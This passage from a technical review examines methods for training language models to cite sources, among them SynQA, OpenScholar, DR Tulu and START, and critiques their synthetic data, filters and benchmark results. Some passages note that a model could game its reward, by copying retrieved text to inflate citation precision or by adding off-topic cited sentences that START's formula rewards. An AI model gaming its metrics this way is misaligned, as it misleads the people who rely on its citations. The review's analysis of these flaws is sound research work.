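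Because longer chunks contain more evidence, Wang and colleagues compared only statements that cited similar amounts of text, such as eight separate sentences and one chunk of eight. Across the 16 combinations of model and amount of text, chunks of four or eight sentences had the best citation F1 in 12, longer chunks in four, and the shortest chunks in none. For Llama-3.3-70B, when statements cited 8 to 15 sentences, F1 was 0.37 with single sentences and 0.67 with chunks of eight. Each model's overall correctness changed by only −2.3% to +4.4% between single sentences and its best chunk size.

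The best chunk size also depended on the task. When Llama-3.3-70B cited 16 to 31 sentences, chunks of four sentences worked best for HotpotQA, which combines separate facts, and chunks of 16 worked best for GovReport, where the evidence forms long continuous passages. Chunk size can also change how the models rank. With chunks of two sentences, the 8B Llama model scored higher than the 70B and 120B models (0.54 against 0.40 and 0.39), but with chunks of four it scored lower than both.

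Wang and colleagues argue that single sentences often lack the context needed to support a claim, but part of the effect comes from the scoring. Suppose a model cites eight sentences and only one fully supports the statement. The citation has a precision of 1 and an F1 of 1 if the sentences are scored as a single chunk, but a precision of 1/8 and an F1 of 0.22 if they are scored separately.

The researchers reply that this doesn't affect recall, because the judge reads all the cited text together, and that recall usually fell with the longest chunks. This is good evidence against very long chunks but not against short ones, since recall was highest with the shortest chunks compared in 7 of the 16 combinations. The main analysis also leaves out statements that cite exactly one sentence, the case fine citations are meant for. And the models had no training in citation, while LongCite's models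 learn to cite spans of several sentences, each of which counts as one citation in LongBench-Cite.

*Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites parts of sentences rather than whole ones. In its example, the question is when the Great Barrier Reef became a UNESCO site. LongCite would cite the full sentence containing the date, 1981, but more than half of that sentence is about threats to the reef, and it never names the reef. The paper's method cites only the clause with the date and the nearest earlier clause that names the reef.

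The training data combined 500 examples annotated by people with 1,000 written by language models and approved by a quality filter. The researchers report that the resulting models produce accurate and concise citations, but tested them on their own small dataset, whose annotations follow the same style.

Both studies found that a sentence on its own can leave out what it is about, which is also why GPT-4o had trouble with pronouns in LongCite's citations. One remedy is to cite the surrounding sentences, and the other is to add only the missing name. We don't yet know which helps readers more, because Wang and colleagues didn't measure how quickly or accurately people check citations of different lengths. After marking 200 statements, their impression was that they often had to read beyond citations of one or two sentences, and had to search for the relevant part in citations of 16 or more.

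## SynQA: choosing the evidence first and writing the question from it

LongCite's pipeline has to search for the evidence behind a finished answer. SynQA, the method in *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues, 2025), reverses this order. It first picks a few sentences, then has a language model write a question and answer from them. Those sentences are the attribution label, so SynQA doesn't need an attribution checker to find the evidence.

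### Finding evidence for an existing answer

A student model trained on SynQA data receives a question q, an already written answer a and a text made up of sentences s₁ to sₙ. It must return the set S of sentences that fully support a as an answer to q. Radevski and colleagues call this task context attribution.

A model that only selects sentences can't cite a source that doesn't exist. But, like LongCite's pipeline, it can't change the answer it is given. Every SynQA answer is also supposed to have evidence, so the student isn't trained to report when an answer has none. Separating answering from citing may still help. In the human evaluation by Saxena and colleagues, systems that added citations after writing the answer gave more correct answers than those that cited while writing (78% against 69%) and had slightly fewer hallucinated citations (37% against 41%).

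A model trained on SynQA could add citations to any model's answers, as IBM's small citation model does. Each example contains a question, an answer and the evidence, so the data could in principle also train a model to write cited answers, but Radevski and colleagues didn't try this. Most of the answers are a sentence or less, so a model would learn little from them about citing throughout a long explanation.

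### From two linked articles to a training example

SynQA builds its main type of example in four steps:

1. A program takes the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article and picks a random sentence that links to another article. It follows the link and picks a sentence there in the same way. It can follow up to two links.
2. Llama 70B receives only the chosen sentences and the titles of their articles. It writes a short factual question and answer based on them.
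3. The program puts the sentences back into their articles and adds distractors, up to three articles on similar subjects for each source article.
4. The student trains with the question, the answer and all the articles as input, and the chosen sentences as the output.

Suppose the program starts from an article on the Guggenheim Museum Bilbao and follows a link to its architect. With simplified text and one distractor, the example might be:

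| Article | Sentence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Guggenheim Museum Bilbao | 1. The museum opened in October 1997. | |
| Guggenheim Museum Bilbao | 2. The architect Frank Gehry designed the building. | evidence |
| Frank Gehry | 3. Gehry was born in Toronto in 1929. | evidence |
| Frank Gehry | 4. He moved to Los Angeles in 1947. | |
| Guggenheim Museum, New York (distractor) | 5. Frank Lloyd Wright designed the building. | |

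Llama 70B receives only sentences 2 and 3. It generates the question "In which city was the architect of the Guggenheim Museum Bilbao born?" and the answer "Toronto". The student then has to pick out sentences 2 and 3 from all five.

SynQA also includes conversations, in which later questions refer back to earlier ones with words like "she" or "there". To create these, Llama 70B reads a whole article, writes 5 to 10 questions with answers, and lists the supporting sentences itself. The evidence labels therefore depend on the model's judgment, much like GLM-4's citations in LongCite.

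The full dataset has about a million examples. Radevski and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on it for one pass. They also screened the training articles for near-copies of the test texts.

### Results without human labels

Humans annotated the correct evidence in the tests, so the scores don't depend on TRUE or any other checker. Precision is the share of selected sentences that are in the annotated evidence, and recall is the share of the annotated evidence that the model selected.

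SQuAD questions usually take one sentence to answer, while HotpotQA questions are meant to need sentences from two articles. QuAC and CoQA consist of conversations, so for this first test Llama 70B rewrote their questions to make sense on their own. The table gives F1 in percent.

| Model | SQuAD | HotpotQA | QuAC, rewritten | CoQA, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, prompting only | 46.7 | 8.9 | 15.4 | 19.4 |
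| Three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, majority vote | 89.2 | 53.2 | 81.8 | 71.5 |
| Llama 70B, prompting only | 95.5 | 52.5 | 88.7 | 79.8 |
| Llama 1B, trained on labels added afterwards | 93.0 | 54.3 | 75.9 | 62.3 |
| Llama 1B, trained on SynQA | 96.1 | 78.2 | 91.1 | 74.8 |

The SynQA student beat Llama 70B, which wrote its training data, on every set except CoQA. The largest gain was on HotpotQA, where Llama 70B had a precision of 87.6% but found only 37.5% of the evidence. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it limited the models to sentences with the explicit information needed, "without adding extra context". In the Gehry example, a model following this instruction could reasonably select sentence 3 alone, because only that sentence mentions Toronto. The student learned from its training examples to include the linking sentence too.

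The student in the fourth row was trained on data made in the usual order, with the evidence chosen last. Several language models voted on which sentences supported the existing answers in SQuAD and HotpotQA, and the student trained on those labels. Its HotpotQA score is close to that of the three-model vote, so it may have picked up similar errors. Radevski and colleagues attribute SynQA's advantage to language models being better at writing than at classifying. That may be right, but SynQA's data also had different questions, many more distinct examples and the conversations. A cleaner test would have Llama 70B label the evidence for SynQA's own questions after they were written.

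### Human-annotated training data

Radevski and colleagues also trained the same 1-billion-parameter model on the human labels in SQuAD and HotpotQA. Those two datasets are therefore in domain for this version of the model, while QuAC and CoQA are out of domain.

| Training data for Llama 1B | SQuAD | HotpotQA | QuAC, rewritten | CoQA, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 98.4 | 28.4 | 89.0 | 71.2 |
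| HotpotQA | 56.0 | 83.5 | 60.1 | 52.0 |
| Both, one pass | 98.3 | 84.0 | 90.2 | 74.8 |
| Both, a million examples with repeats | 98.3 | 86.1 | 86.6 | 72.2 |
| SynQA | 96.1 | 78.2 | 91.1 | 74.8 |
| SynQA and both human sets | 98.2 | 85.8 | 93.6 | 77.6 |

Training on human labels gave better in-domain results than training on SynQA data, by about 2 points on SQuAD and 6 to 8 on HotpotQA. The HotpotQA gap comes from recall, which was 69.4% with SynQA and 78.9% after one pass through both human-labeled sets. One possible reason is that SynQA takes only one sentence from each linked article, while HotpotQA's evidence can include two from the same article.

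The out-of-domain results in the table support a weaker claim than Radevski and colleagues' conclusion that SynQA consistently did better than human data. Compared with a student trained on one pass through both human datasets, SynQA was 0.9 points ahead on QuAC and level on CoQA. It had a clear lead only over the student trained on a million human-labeled examples. SQuAD and HotpotQA together have roughly 180,000 training examples, so that student must have been trained on them five or six times over, and its out-of-domain scores fell as a result.

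SynQA also needed far more distinct examples to match the human data. Scores on these four test sets rose steadily as the synthetic data grew from 130,000 examples to a million. With 130,000, the SynQA student would therefore have scored below the human-trained one, at least on CoQA. *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (Ashok and May, 2024) compared equal amounts of human and synthetic data for fact-checking and question answering, and found purely synthetic data worse even on unfamiliar test sets.

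Training on SynQA and human labels together gave the best out-of-domain scores. Variety in the training data also seems to matter. The student trained only on SQuAD found just 20% of HotpotQA's evidence, presumably because it had learned to stop at one sentence. The student trained only on HotpotQA selected too many sentences on SQuAD.

### Conversations

SynQA's lead was much larger on the original conversations. OR-QuAC is a version of QuAC, and DoQA has conversations about cooking, travel and movies from Stack Exchange forums.

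| Model | QuAC | CoQA | OR-QuAC | DoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, prompting only | 86.7 | 75.5 | 89.6 | 84.1 |
| Llama 70B, prompting only | 88.1 | 81.1 | 83.9 | 83.5 |
| Llama 1B, both human sets, one pass | 69.0 | 70.8 | 59.5 | 62.2 |
| Llama 1B, SynQA | 91.3 | 76.2 | 94.0 | 90.2 |
| Llama 1B, SynQA and both human sets | 91.7 | 77.5 | 93.2 | 90.2 |

The comparison with human labels is uneven because SynQA contains conversations, while SQuAD and HotpotQA don't. It shows that a student model needs training on follow-up questions, whether people or a model write them. Llama 70B also chose the evidence itself in SynQA's conversational examples. No experiment separates these examples from the other type of SynQA data, so we can't tell how much of SynQA's success comes from choosing the evidence first.

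Llama 70B stayed ahead on CoQA in both forms. CoQA draws on children's stories, literature, school exams and news, while SynQA draws only on Wikipedia. But the student did very well on DoQA, which doesn't come from Wikipedia either, so the source of the text can't fully explain Llama 70B's lead.

### Do the highlighted sentences help people?

Radevski and colleagues asked 12 people to judge whether answers were correct according to a text. Each person worked under three conditions, and the order varied between people to cancel out the effect of practice.

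| Highlighted sentences | Average time per answer | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 171.8 seconds | 84.1% |
| Chosen by Llama 1B without training | 163.4 seconds | 77.3% |
| Chosen by the SynQA student | 148.6 seconds | 86.4% |

SynQA's highlights reduced the time taken by about 14%, but the gain in accuracy is too small to rely on. If each participant judged the same number of answers in each condition, the smallest number that fits all three percentages is 11. The gain over no highlights would then be three judgments out of 132. Radevski and colleagues acknowledge that a larger study is needed.

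The untrained model's highlights were mostly wrong, and people who saw them worked slightly faster than people who saw no highlights but made more mistakes. Poor citations may therefore be worse than none if readers trust them instead of reading the text.

### How far the guarantee goes

Hiding the distractors from SynQA's generator guarantees only that it doesn't copy from them. The generator may still add something from its training data, and it can't check whether the distractors also answer its question. The match between evidence and answer therefore isn't guaranteed to be perfect, although *Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution*, an article for general readers from NEC Laboratories Europe, the institute behind SynQA, calls it perfect because the generator isn't shown the distractors.

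Both problems appear in the example that Radevski and colleagues use to illustrate the method. The question is in which arena Michael Jordan won his NBA championships with the Chicago Bulls, and the answer is the United Center. The chosen sentences are:

- Jordan won six championships with the Bulls.
- The Bulls play their home games at the United Center.
- The United Center is an indoor arena in Chicago.

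None of them gives the team's home at the time, so the answer is unsupported. It is also partly false, because the Bulls won three of the six titles from 1991 to 1993 and the United Center didn't open until August 1994. The next sentence in the arena's article, which describes the arena as the home of the Bulls, supports the answer as much as the second chosen sentence does, but the label omits it. A student trained on this example would learn to reject good evidence. The example may have been simplified for the diagram, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

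Radevski and colleagues measured neither error. They rely on a prompt instruction to use only the sentences provided to prevent added facts, but Llama 70B doesn't always keep to the text it is given. When it rewrote the QuAC and CoQA conversations, it changed the answer in all three published examples. In one, it added the month, November, to "She gave birth to her daughter Sofia". The month may have come from the surrounding passage, which the generator of linked questions isn't given, but the model could just as easily have added a fact from its training data.

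On alternative evidence, they say distractors rarely contain part of the answer, but they give no count. In the Gehry example, an article on the Walt Disney Concert Hall would be a natural distractor, and it might call the architect "Toronto-born". In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to look for relevant passages that training sets for search engines had labeled irrelevant. They found at least one for 5.6% of the HotpotQA questions and for more than half of those in MS MARCO, a set of real search queries. SynQA is more like HotpotQA, so the lower figure is probably the better guide. But it doesn't cover repetition within the source articles, which is the problem in the Jordan example.

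A label can also include sentences that the answer doesn't need. If the chosen sentences don't combine naturally, Llama 70B may write a question that needs only one of them, and the rest are unnecessary if the program keeps them in the label. Llama also returns a list of the sentences it used, but a label taken from that list is again a model's judgment. Questions written by people have a similar weakness. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, found that people could answer over 80% of HotpotQA questions without seeing all the paragraphs supposedly required.

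Similar projects do check their data. In *Source2Synth*, Lupidi, Gemmell and colleagues (2024) also wrote questions from pairs of related Wikipedia articles, but discarded those that a trained model couldn't answer in three tries. Their filtering and repair step removed about 13%. START generates the source documents as well. *Advancing Large Language Model Attribution through Self-Improving* (2024) reports that 92.3% of the statements in START's data were fully supported when checked with TRUE.

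Neither check would find alternative evidence, but *UltraBERT-JEV* (2026) describes a test that could. A model answers the question from the full document, from the proposed evidence alone, and from the document with that evidence removed. If the evidence is good, the model gives the same answer from the full document and from the evidence alone, but not once the evidence is removed. If the model still answered "Toronto" without sentences 2 and 3, either another sentence would support that answer or the model could answer from its training. Asking the question with no document would help distinguish these two explanations.

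## OpenScholar: training on scientific answers that a model has criticized and revised

SynQA's questions have short answers that a few sentences can support, but a question about the state of research on a subject needs evidence from many papers, and a model's first answer is often incomplete. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method in which a language model criticizes and revises its own drafts, and a smaller model trains on both the finished answers and the steps in between. The criticism is written in ordinary sentences, whereas Self-RAG, an earlier method whose development Akari Asai also led, uses reflection tokens.

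The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built OpenScholar, a pipeline that works with any language model, with the University of Washington. OpenScholar-8B is an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the pipeline's output. The preprint appeared in November 2024, and *Nature* accepted the final version in early 2026, according to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026).

### From an abstract to a revised answer

Llama-3.1-70B does all the writing. Asai and colleagues chose 10,000 papers published after 2017, and the model wrote questions from their abstracts that might take several papers to answer. Each question then went through the pipeline:

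1. A search collects passages from a store of 45 million open-access papers, from the Semantic Scholar search engine and from academic websites. A second model, the reranker, scores them against the question, and the pipeline keeps the best, with at most three from any one paper.
2. Llama writes a draft with citations.
3. Llama writes up to three criticisms of the draft. If something is missing, it also writes a search query.
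4. Llama revises the answer once for each criticism, using any new passages.
5. Llama checks that the claims that need citations have them, and adds any that are missing.

Here is how an invented question might pass through the loop:

| Output | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | Which methods have researchers tested to help corals survive marine heatwaves? |
| Draft | Covers the breeding of heat-tolerant corals and the shading of reefs. |
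| First criticism | "The answer leaves out the algae that live inside corals." A search query for studies of these algae follows. |
| First revision | Adds an experiment in which algae grown for years at high temperatures made coral larvae more tolerant of heat, and cites a new passage. |
| Second criticism | "Separate the laboratory results from tests on real reefs." |
| Second revision | Groups the methods by where researchers tested them. |
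| Final answer | Adds a missing citation to the sentence on shading. |

The loop produces three kinds of training example. In the first, the model learns to write the final answer, given the question. In the second, it learns to write the criticisms, given the draft. In the third, it learns to write the next version of the answer, given the previous version and one criticism. The coral question could therefore supply four examples, including one for each revision. Asai and colleagues found that training on the intermediate outputs helped small models write more useful criticism. They also wanted the small model to write better answers without going through the loop.

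### The filters and the training mix

Llama-3.1-70B also filters the data. It first compares the final answer with the first draft and keeps the better one. It chose the first draft about 20% of the time, because repeated revision can spoil good passages or add repetition. It then gives the chosen answer two scores out of 5, one for organization and one for factual precision and citation accuracy combined, and discards the answer if either score is below 4.5.

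The final dataset has 130,135 examples, half of them general instructions and half scientific. The scientific half also includes existing tasks based on research papers, as well as claims to verify and yes-or-no questions that a model wrote from abstracts. Asai and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the mixture for two passes.

The same model writes the question, the draft, the criticism and the revision, then checks the citations and grades the result. Like Self-RAG's generator, it may therefore approve its own mistakes. New searches add evidence only where its criticism has identified a gap.

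A model's preference for its own writing shouldn't affect the first filter much, since the same model wrote both versions, but it could inflate the ratings in the second. Asai and colleagues cite this bias as a reason not to use model-written reference answers in their benchmark. Ratings out of 5 are also imprecise. Another grading model, which they used for the benchmark, gave the same rating as human experts only about half the time for organization and coverage.

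### A benchmark of literature questions

The team's benchmark, ScholarQABench, combines three existing sets of questions about single papers with four new sets that require several papers. Experts wrote all 2,967 new questions:

- 100 in computer science, each with a list of points that a good answer should contain;
- 1,451 in biomedicine and 1,308 in neuroscience, without reference answers;
- 108 across computer science, biomedicine and physics, each with a cited answer that took an expert 56 minutes on average.

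For the computer science questions, an OpenAI model grades correctness. The experts' points count for 60% of the grade, and general qualities such as length and the presence of citations count for the rest, so the "correctness" score partly measures style and citation. The experts also often asked for background that language models supply easily but that the question didn't strictly require.

Citation F1 follows ALCE's definitions, but the scorer is a smaller attribution model that was not used to filter OpenScholar's training data. The scorer checks one sentence at a time, so it can mark a sentence as unsupported when the citation is in an adjacent sentence.

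### Results against larger systems

The table gives correctness for the computer science questions and citation F1 for all four new sets. "Simple retrieval" means the model receives passages from OpenScholar's store and answers once.

| System | Correctness | Citation F1, computer science | Citation F1, mixed subjects | Citation F1, biomedicine | Citation F1, neuroscience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
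| Llama-3.1-8B, simple retrieval | 46.7 | 26.1 | 25.3 | 38.0 | 36.8 |
| OpenScholar-8B | 51.1 | 47.9 | 42.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, OpenScholar pipeline | 52.5 | 45.9 | 54.7 | 55.9 | 63.1 |
| GPT-4o, from memory | 45.0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o, simple retrieval | 52.4 | 31.1 | 31.5 | 36.3 | 21.9 |
| GPT-4o, OpenScholar pipeline | 57.7 | 39.5 | 37.5 | 51.5 | 43.5 |
| PaperQA2 | 45.6 | 48.0 | 47.2 | 56.7 | 56.0 |

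OpenScholar-8B cited much better than the untrained model with simple retrieval, and better than GPT-4o in any form on three of the four sets. PaperQA2, a literature-review system built on GPT-4o, cited about as well as OpenScholar-8B or better on three sets, but its answers were less correct. With the same pipeline, the 70-billion-parameter Llama that wrote the training data scored higher than OpenScholar-8B on everything except computer science citations. LongCite's trained model, however, cited better overall than the pipeline that produced its training data.

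In the launch post, *Scientific literature synthesis with retrieval-augmented language models*, Asai (2024) reports that OpenScholar-8B beat GPT-4o by 6.1%. This is the gap in correctness when GPT-4o answered from memory. With simple retrieval, GPT-4o was slightly more correct than OpenScholar-8B.

When GPT-4o cited papers from memory, it invented 79% of them in computer science and 95% in biomedicine. OpenScholar-8B invented none in the same test. But Asai warns that the system can still cite a paper from memory instead of from the search results, and that paper may not exist.

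### How much came from training

Asai and colleagues removed one part of the system at a time and tested it on the computer science questions:

| Version of OpenScholar-8B | Correctness | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 51.3 | 47.9 |
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B in the same pipeline | 49.4 | 42.3 |
| No reranking of passages | 49.6 | 28.2 |
| No criticism and revision when answering | 51.1 | 50.2 |
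| No final citation check | 49.3 | 44.0 |

The pipeline accounts for about three quarters of the improvement in citations. It raised the untrained model's citation F1 from 26.1 with simple retrieval to 42.3, and training the model that writes the answers added another 5.6 points.

The reranker mattered most. It was also trained on synthetic data, Llama 3 70B's ratings of how relevant passages were, so those ratings may have helped more than the synthetic example answers did. The experiment can't confirm this because it removed reranking entirely instead of using a reranker that hadn't been trained on the ratings.

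Training helped more when the model was given more passages. As their number grew, the untrained model's citation F1 fell as low as 10, while the trained model's stayed around 40.

Without the loop of criticism and revision, OpenScholar-8B was about as correct and cited slightly better. For GPT-4o, removing the loop lowered correctness by 2.6 points and citation F1 by 8.5. Perhaps the 8B model had learned from its training data to write answers that needed less revision, as intended, or it may be too weak to benefit from its own criticism. Testing the untrained 8B model with and without the loop would help distinguish these explanations.

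OpenScholar also lacks a more important comparison, between a model trained on the first drafts and the same model trained on the revised answers. This would show whether revision makes better training data. The ablation compares the whole training mixture with no training, so some of the 5.6 points could come from the other scientific tasks or the general instructions.

### The comparison with experts

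Sixteen experts compared the systems' answers with the 108 expert-written ones. They didn't know which was which, and they never judged answers to their own questions. The figures are percentages of comparisons.

| System | Preferred to the expert's answer | Tie | Expert's answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, from memory | 31.9 | 13.8 | 54.2 |
| OpenScholar-8B | 50.8 | 12.3 | 36.9 |
| GPT-4o, OpenScholar pipeline | 70.0 | 6.8 | 23.2 |

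The judges rated OpenScholar-8B's answers above the experts' for coverage, but below them for organization and relevance. Its answers averaged 579 words, twice the experts' 290. In the published version, the two systems' answers averaged 706 and 1,447 words and the experts' averaged 424, according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot 'outperforms PhDs on literature reviews'*.

To test the effect of length, Asai and colleagues had GPT-4o shorten 50 of its OpenScholar answers to about 333 words. Judges still preferred these or called a tie in 75% of cases, close to the 77% for the full answers. Length therefore explains little of GPT-4o's success. The researchers didn't repeat the test with the 8B model, whose lead was smaller.

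Asai and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may have paid more attention to the writing than to the facts, and one published comparison supports this. The question was about recent work that adapts auto-regressive models, which read text from left to right, to search for passages, and how these models compare with encoders that read in both directions. OpenScholar-8B presented ERNIE-Search, which is built on a bidirectional encoder, as a leading auto-regressive example. The judge gave the answer full marks for organization, relevance and coverage, and preferred it to an expert's answer that named suitable models.

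The claim that OpenScholar cites as accurately as experts is based on the automatic scorer's results. On these 108 questions, OpenScholar-8B and the experts both had a citation F1 of about 43. Experts are unlikely to leave more than half of their sentences unsupported, so the score probably reflects the scorer's strictness as well as real mistakes.

This experiment compares a system's answers with experts' answers, but no model trained on the experts' answers, so it doesn't compare synthetic training data with human demonstrations. Asai and colleagues needed those answers for testing, and 108 would make a very small training set. Experts would need more than 9,000 hours to write 10,000 such answers at 56 minutes each.

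### From criticism to scoring criteria

The group's next system, *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025), searches in several steps and writes longer reports. Its long-form training questions come from real users, including OpenScholar users. GPT-5, a stronger model, wrote the training examples, which include the searches and reasoning as well as the cited answer. The filter checks long answers only for format. About 16,000 examples, including short factual questions, remained for fine-tuning Qwen3-8B.

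In the second stage, reinforcement learning, criticism becomes a score instead of a request for revision. A language model writes a *rubric*, a list of criteria for one question, and a judge decides how well an answer y meets each criterion r:

score = [w₁ × J(r₁, y) + … + w_K × J(r_K, y)] ÷ (sum of the positive weights).

J is 0, 0.5 or 1, and a criterion that describes a fault has a negative weight. Suppose the coral question has a criterion for covering algae (weight 2), one for field tests (weight 1) and one for copying sources word for word (weight −1). An answer that covers algae fully and field tests partly, but copies throughout, scores (2 + 0.5 − 1) ÷ 3 = 0.5.

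The first criteria for most questions come from a web search. During training, the rubric writer compares several of the model's answers and adds criteria for new strengths and faults. One fault is copying retrieved text to raise citation precision, the same shortcut that inflated ALCE's scores. The program drops criteria on which all the answers score the same, because they don't distinguish good answers from bad ones.

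Across four benchmarks that call for long answers, Qwen3-8B with search tools averaged 31.9. Fine-tuning raised the average to 53.9 and reinforcement learning raised it to 65.6, about level with OpenAI's Deep Research, which averaged 64.9. On the successor to OpenScholar's computer science questions, the corresponding scores for Qwen3-8B were 57.2, 72.3 and 88.3.

Shao and colleagues also tested whether the gains depended on a stronger critic. They normally used two OpenAI models to write the rubrics and judge the answers. When Qwen3-8B, the student's starting model, did both jobs, the average score after 1,000 training steps was 58.3, against 59.6 with the OpenAI models. A critic can be useful, then, without being more capable than the writer. They attribute this to the extra information the critic receives, namely search results and competing answers. But the student had already learned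 from GPT-5, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could reach this level by itself.

The models with the highest training scores didn't always do best on the benchmarks, perhaps because they had learned the preferences of one judge.

In 2026 other groups made the research tasks synthetic too. *QUEST* (2026) builds questions from trees of grading criteria and uses them to train models of up to 35 billion parameters in citation and other skills. The largest model had the best overall results on eight benchmarks among recent open-weight research agents. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) starts from a tree of evidence and writes the question and its criteria together, much as SynQA writes a question from chosen sentences. According to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), which builds on both, the criteria need to be relevant to the question as well as supported by evidence. Otherwise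 training could reward a report for including well-sourced but irrelevant facts.

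## START: three rounds of training on a model's own cited answers

START ("Self-Taught AttRibuTion") tests how far a model can improve its citations without a stronger teacher such as GPT-5, which DR Tulu used. Huang, Feng and colleagues, who also led the work on FRONT, introduced the method in *Advancing Large Language Model Attribution through Self-Improving* (2024). The base version of Llama-2-13B writes both the cited answers and the documents they cite, then trains on its best answers for three rounds. Nobody writes or labels answers for it, and the only outside model is TRUE, which judges the citations.

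Only 3.24% of the cited answers sampled from the untrained model passed the filter, which left little to train on. START therefore begins with a warm-up on easier, synthetic examples.

### Writing documents to fit an answer

The warm-up data starts from 5,000 questions in the style of ELI5, taken from an existing dataset. Each goes through five steps:

1. Llama answers the question from memory, in at most five sentences and without citations.
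2. It splits the answer into *atomic claims*, each of which contains one piece of information.
3. A program puts the claims into groups at random.
4. Llama writes a document of about 100 words for each group. The program adds documents written for other questions as distractors.
5. Each sentence of the original answer receives citations to the documents that Llama wrote from its claims.

Suppose the question is why leaves change color in autumn. Llama answers: "As the days shorten, trees stop making chlorophyll, which reveals yellow pigments already in the leaves. Some trees also make red pigments." The claims might end up in these groups:

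| Claim | Document written from it |
|---|---|
| Trees stop making chlorophyll as the days shorten. | 1 |
| The loss of chlorophyll reveals yellow pigments. | 2 |
| Some trees make red pigments in autumn. | 1 |

The first sentence of the answer then cites documents 1 and 2, and the second cites document 1. Document 3 is a distractor about ocean tides. The random grouping spreads each answer over several sources, so the model practices combining them.

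As in SynQA, the answers match their evidence because of how the data is made. According to TRUE, 94.1% of the statements had no irrelevant citations. The documents may well contain errors, since a 13-billion-parameter model wrote them from memory, but an answer that repeats such an error still teaches the model to follow its sources. A greater weakness is that Llama wrote each document around the claims it has to support, while real search results may cover only half a claim or express it in quite different words.

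Huang and colleagues used only a fifth of this data for the warm-up, in two passes. They wanted to avoid overfitting so that the model would still produce varied answers in later rounds.

### One round of training

Each round has four steps:

1. The current model writes several cited answers to each synthetic question, using the synthetic documents.
2. A program gives each answer three scores and combines them into a reward.
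3. The model trains for three passes on the answers with the highest reward.
4. The model trains for one more pass on preference pairs, in which the top answer is preferred to a worse one.

The resulting model writes the answers for the next round. The three scores are:

- **AttrScore** is the share of an answer's statements that TRUE judges the cited documents to support.
- **CompreScore** is the share of the claims in the original synthetic answer that the new answer also contains, again judged by entailment.
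- **RobustScore** measures the influence of the distractors. For an answer y to a question q, it is P(y | q, relevant documents) ÷ P(y | q, all documents), where P is the probability the model assigns to the answer.

If the distractors make the model less likely to write the answer, RobustScore rises above 1. The combined reward is

Reward = 1{AttrScore = 1} × CompreScore ÷ RobustScore.

The first factor is 1 if every statement has full support and 0 otherwise. An answer also needs a CompreScore of at least 0.8 to be used for fine-tuning.

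Here are three possible answers to the question about leaves, with invented values for RobustScore:

| Candidate | AttrScore | CompreScore | RobustScore | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: all three claims, correctly cited | 1 | 3/3 | 1.25 | 1 × 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.80 |
| B: correctly cited, but without the red pigments | 1 | 2/3 | 1.00 | 1 × 0.67 ÷ 1.00 = 0.67 |
| C: all three claims, but cites the tides document for the red pigments | 1/2 | 3/3 | 1.10 | 0 |

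The model trains on candidate A, and candidates B and C then serve as the rejected answers in preference pairs. Pairing A with B teaches the model to be more complete, and pairing A with C teaches it to cite more accurately. Huang and colleagues made no pairs for robustness because the fine-tuned model already resisted distractors well.

Requiring support for every statement favors short answers, as it does in SynSciQA's second filter. If each statement independently has a 90% chance of passing, an answer with two statements passes 81% of the time and one with five passes 59% of the time. CompreScore counters this by penalizing omissions.

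Huang and colleagues describe a RobustScore near 1 as ideal, but because the formula divides by RobustScore, values below 1 earn a higher reward. Suppose a fourth candidate adds a sentence about tides to candidate A and correctly cites document 3 for it. The model would be less likely to write that sentence without document 3, so RobustScore might be 0.5. The reward would then be 1 × 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2.0, the highest of the four, even though the added sentence is off topic. This may have been rare in practice, since a model is unlikely to mention tides when answering a question about leaves.

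### Citations and correctness, round by round

Huang and colleagues tested the model on real questions with retrieved passages. They measured correctness as the share of expected short answers included in the response for ASQA, the share of expected claims included for ELI5, and accuracy for StrategyQA. All figures are percentages.

| Stage | ASQA citation F1 | ELI5 citation F1 | StrategyQA citation F1 | ASQA correctness | ELI5 correctness | StrategyQA correctness |
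|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | 38.9 | 16.5 | 25.4 | 35.2 | 13.4 | 65.6 |
| Warm-up | 23.5 | 10.0 | 9.5 | 39.2 | 11.9 | 61.2 |
| Round 1 | 72.0 | 48.9 | 46.4 | 42.2 | 11.3 | 73.4 |
| Round 2 | 78.5 | 65.3 | 53.0 | 42.9 | 10.0 | 72.7 |
| Round 3 | 80.0 | 65.6 | 58.2 | 44.2 | 9.6 | 69.6 |

The first round produced most of the improvement in citations. The third added little on ASQA and ELI5, though the StrategyQA score rose another 5.2 points. The paper's headline gain of 25.13% is START's average relative improvement over earlier methods across the three datasets, or about 12 percentage points.

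After the warm-up alone, the model cited sources worse than a prompted model did. Part of this gap may come from comparing different versions of Llama-2-13B. START trains the base version, but the prompting scores for ASQA and ELI5 are identical to published scores for the chat version, which has been trained to follow instructions.

The effect on correctness varied by dataset. On ASQA, the model included more of the expected answers after every round. On StrategyQA, accuracy peaked in the first round and then fell by 3.8 points, though with 490 test questions a drop of that size could be chance. Accuracy was still higher than the prompted model's.

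The decline on ELI5 is harder to dismiss. The share of expected claims that the answers included fell in every round, from 11.9% to 9.6%, a loss of about a fifth. START's training questions are in the style of ELI5, so unfamiliar questions can't be the reason. The synthetic documents may be the cause. They contain every claim in the answer Llama is trained to reproduce, so its answers in training can be both complete and fully supported. Real search results often lack the expected claims, and a model that has learned to write only what it can cite will leave those claims out, even if it could produce them from memory.

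### What the warm-up and the preference pairs add

The warm-up did little for the test scores, but it gave the first round far more to learn from. The pass rate is the share of sampled answers that the filter accepted:

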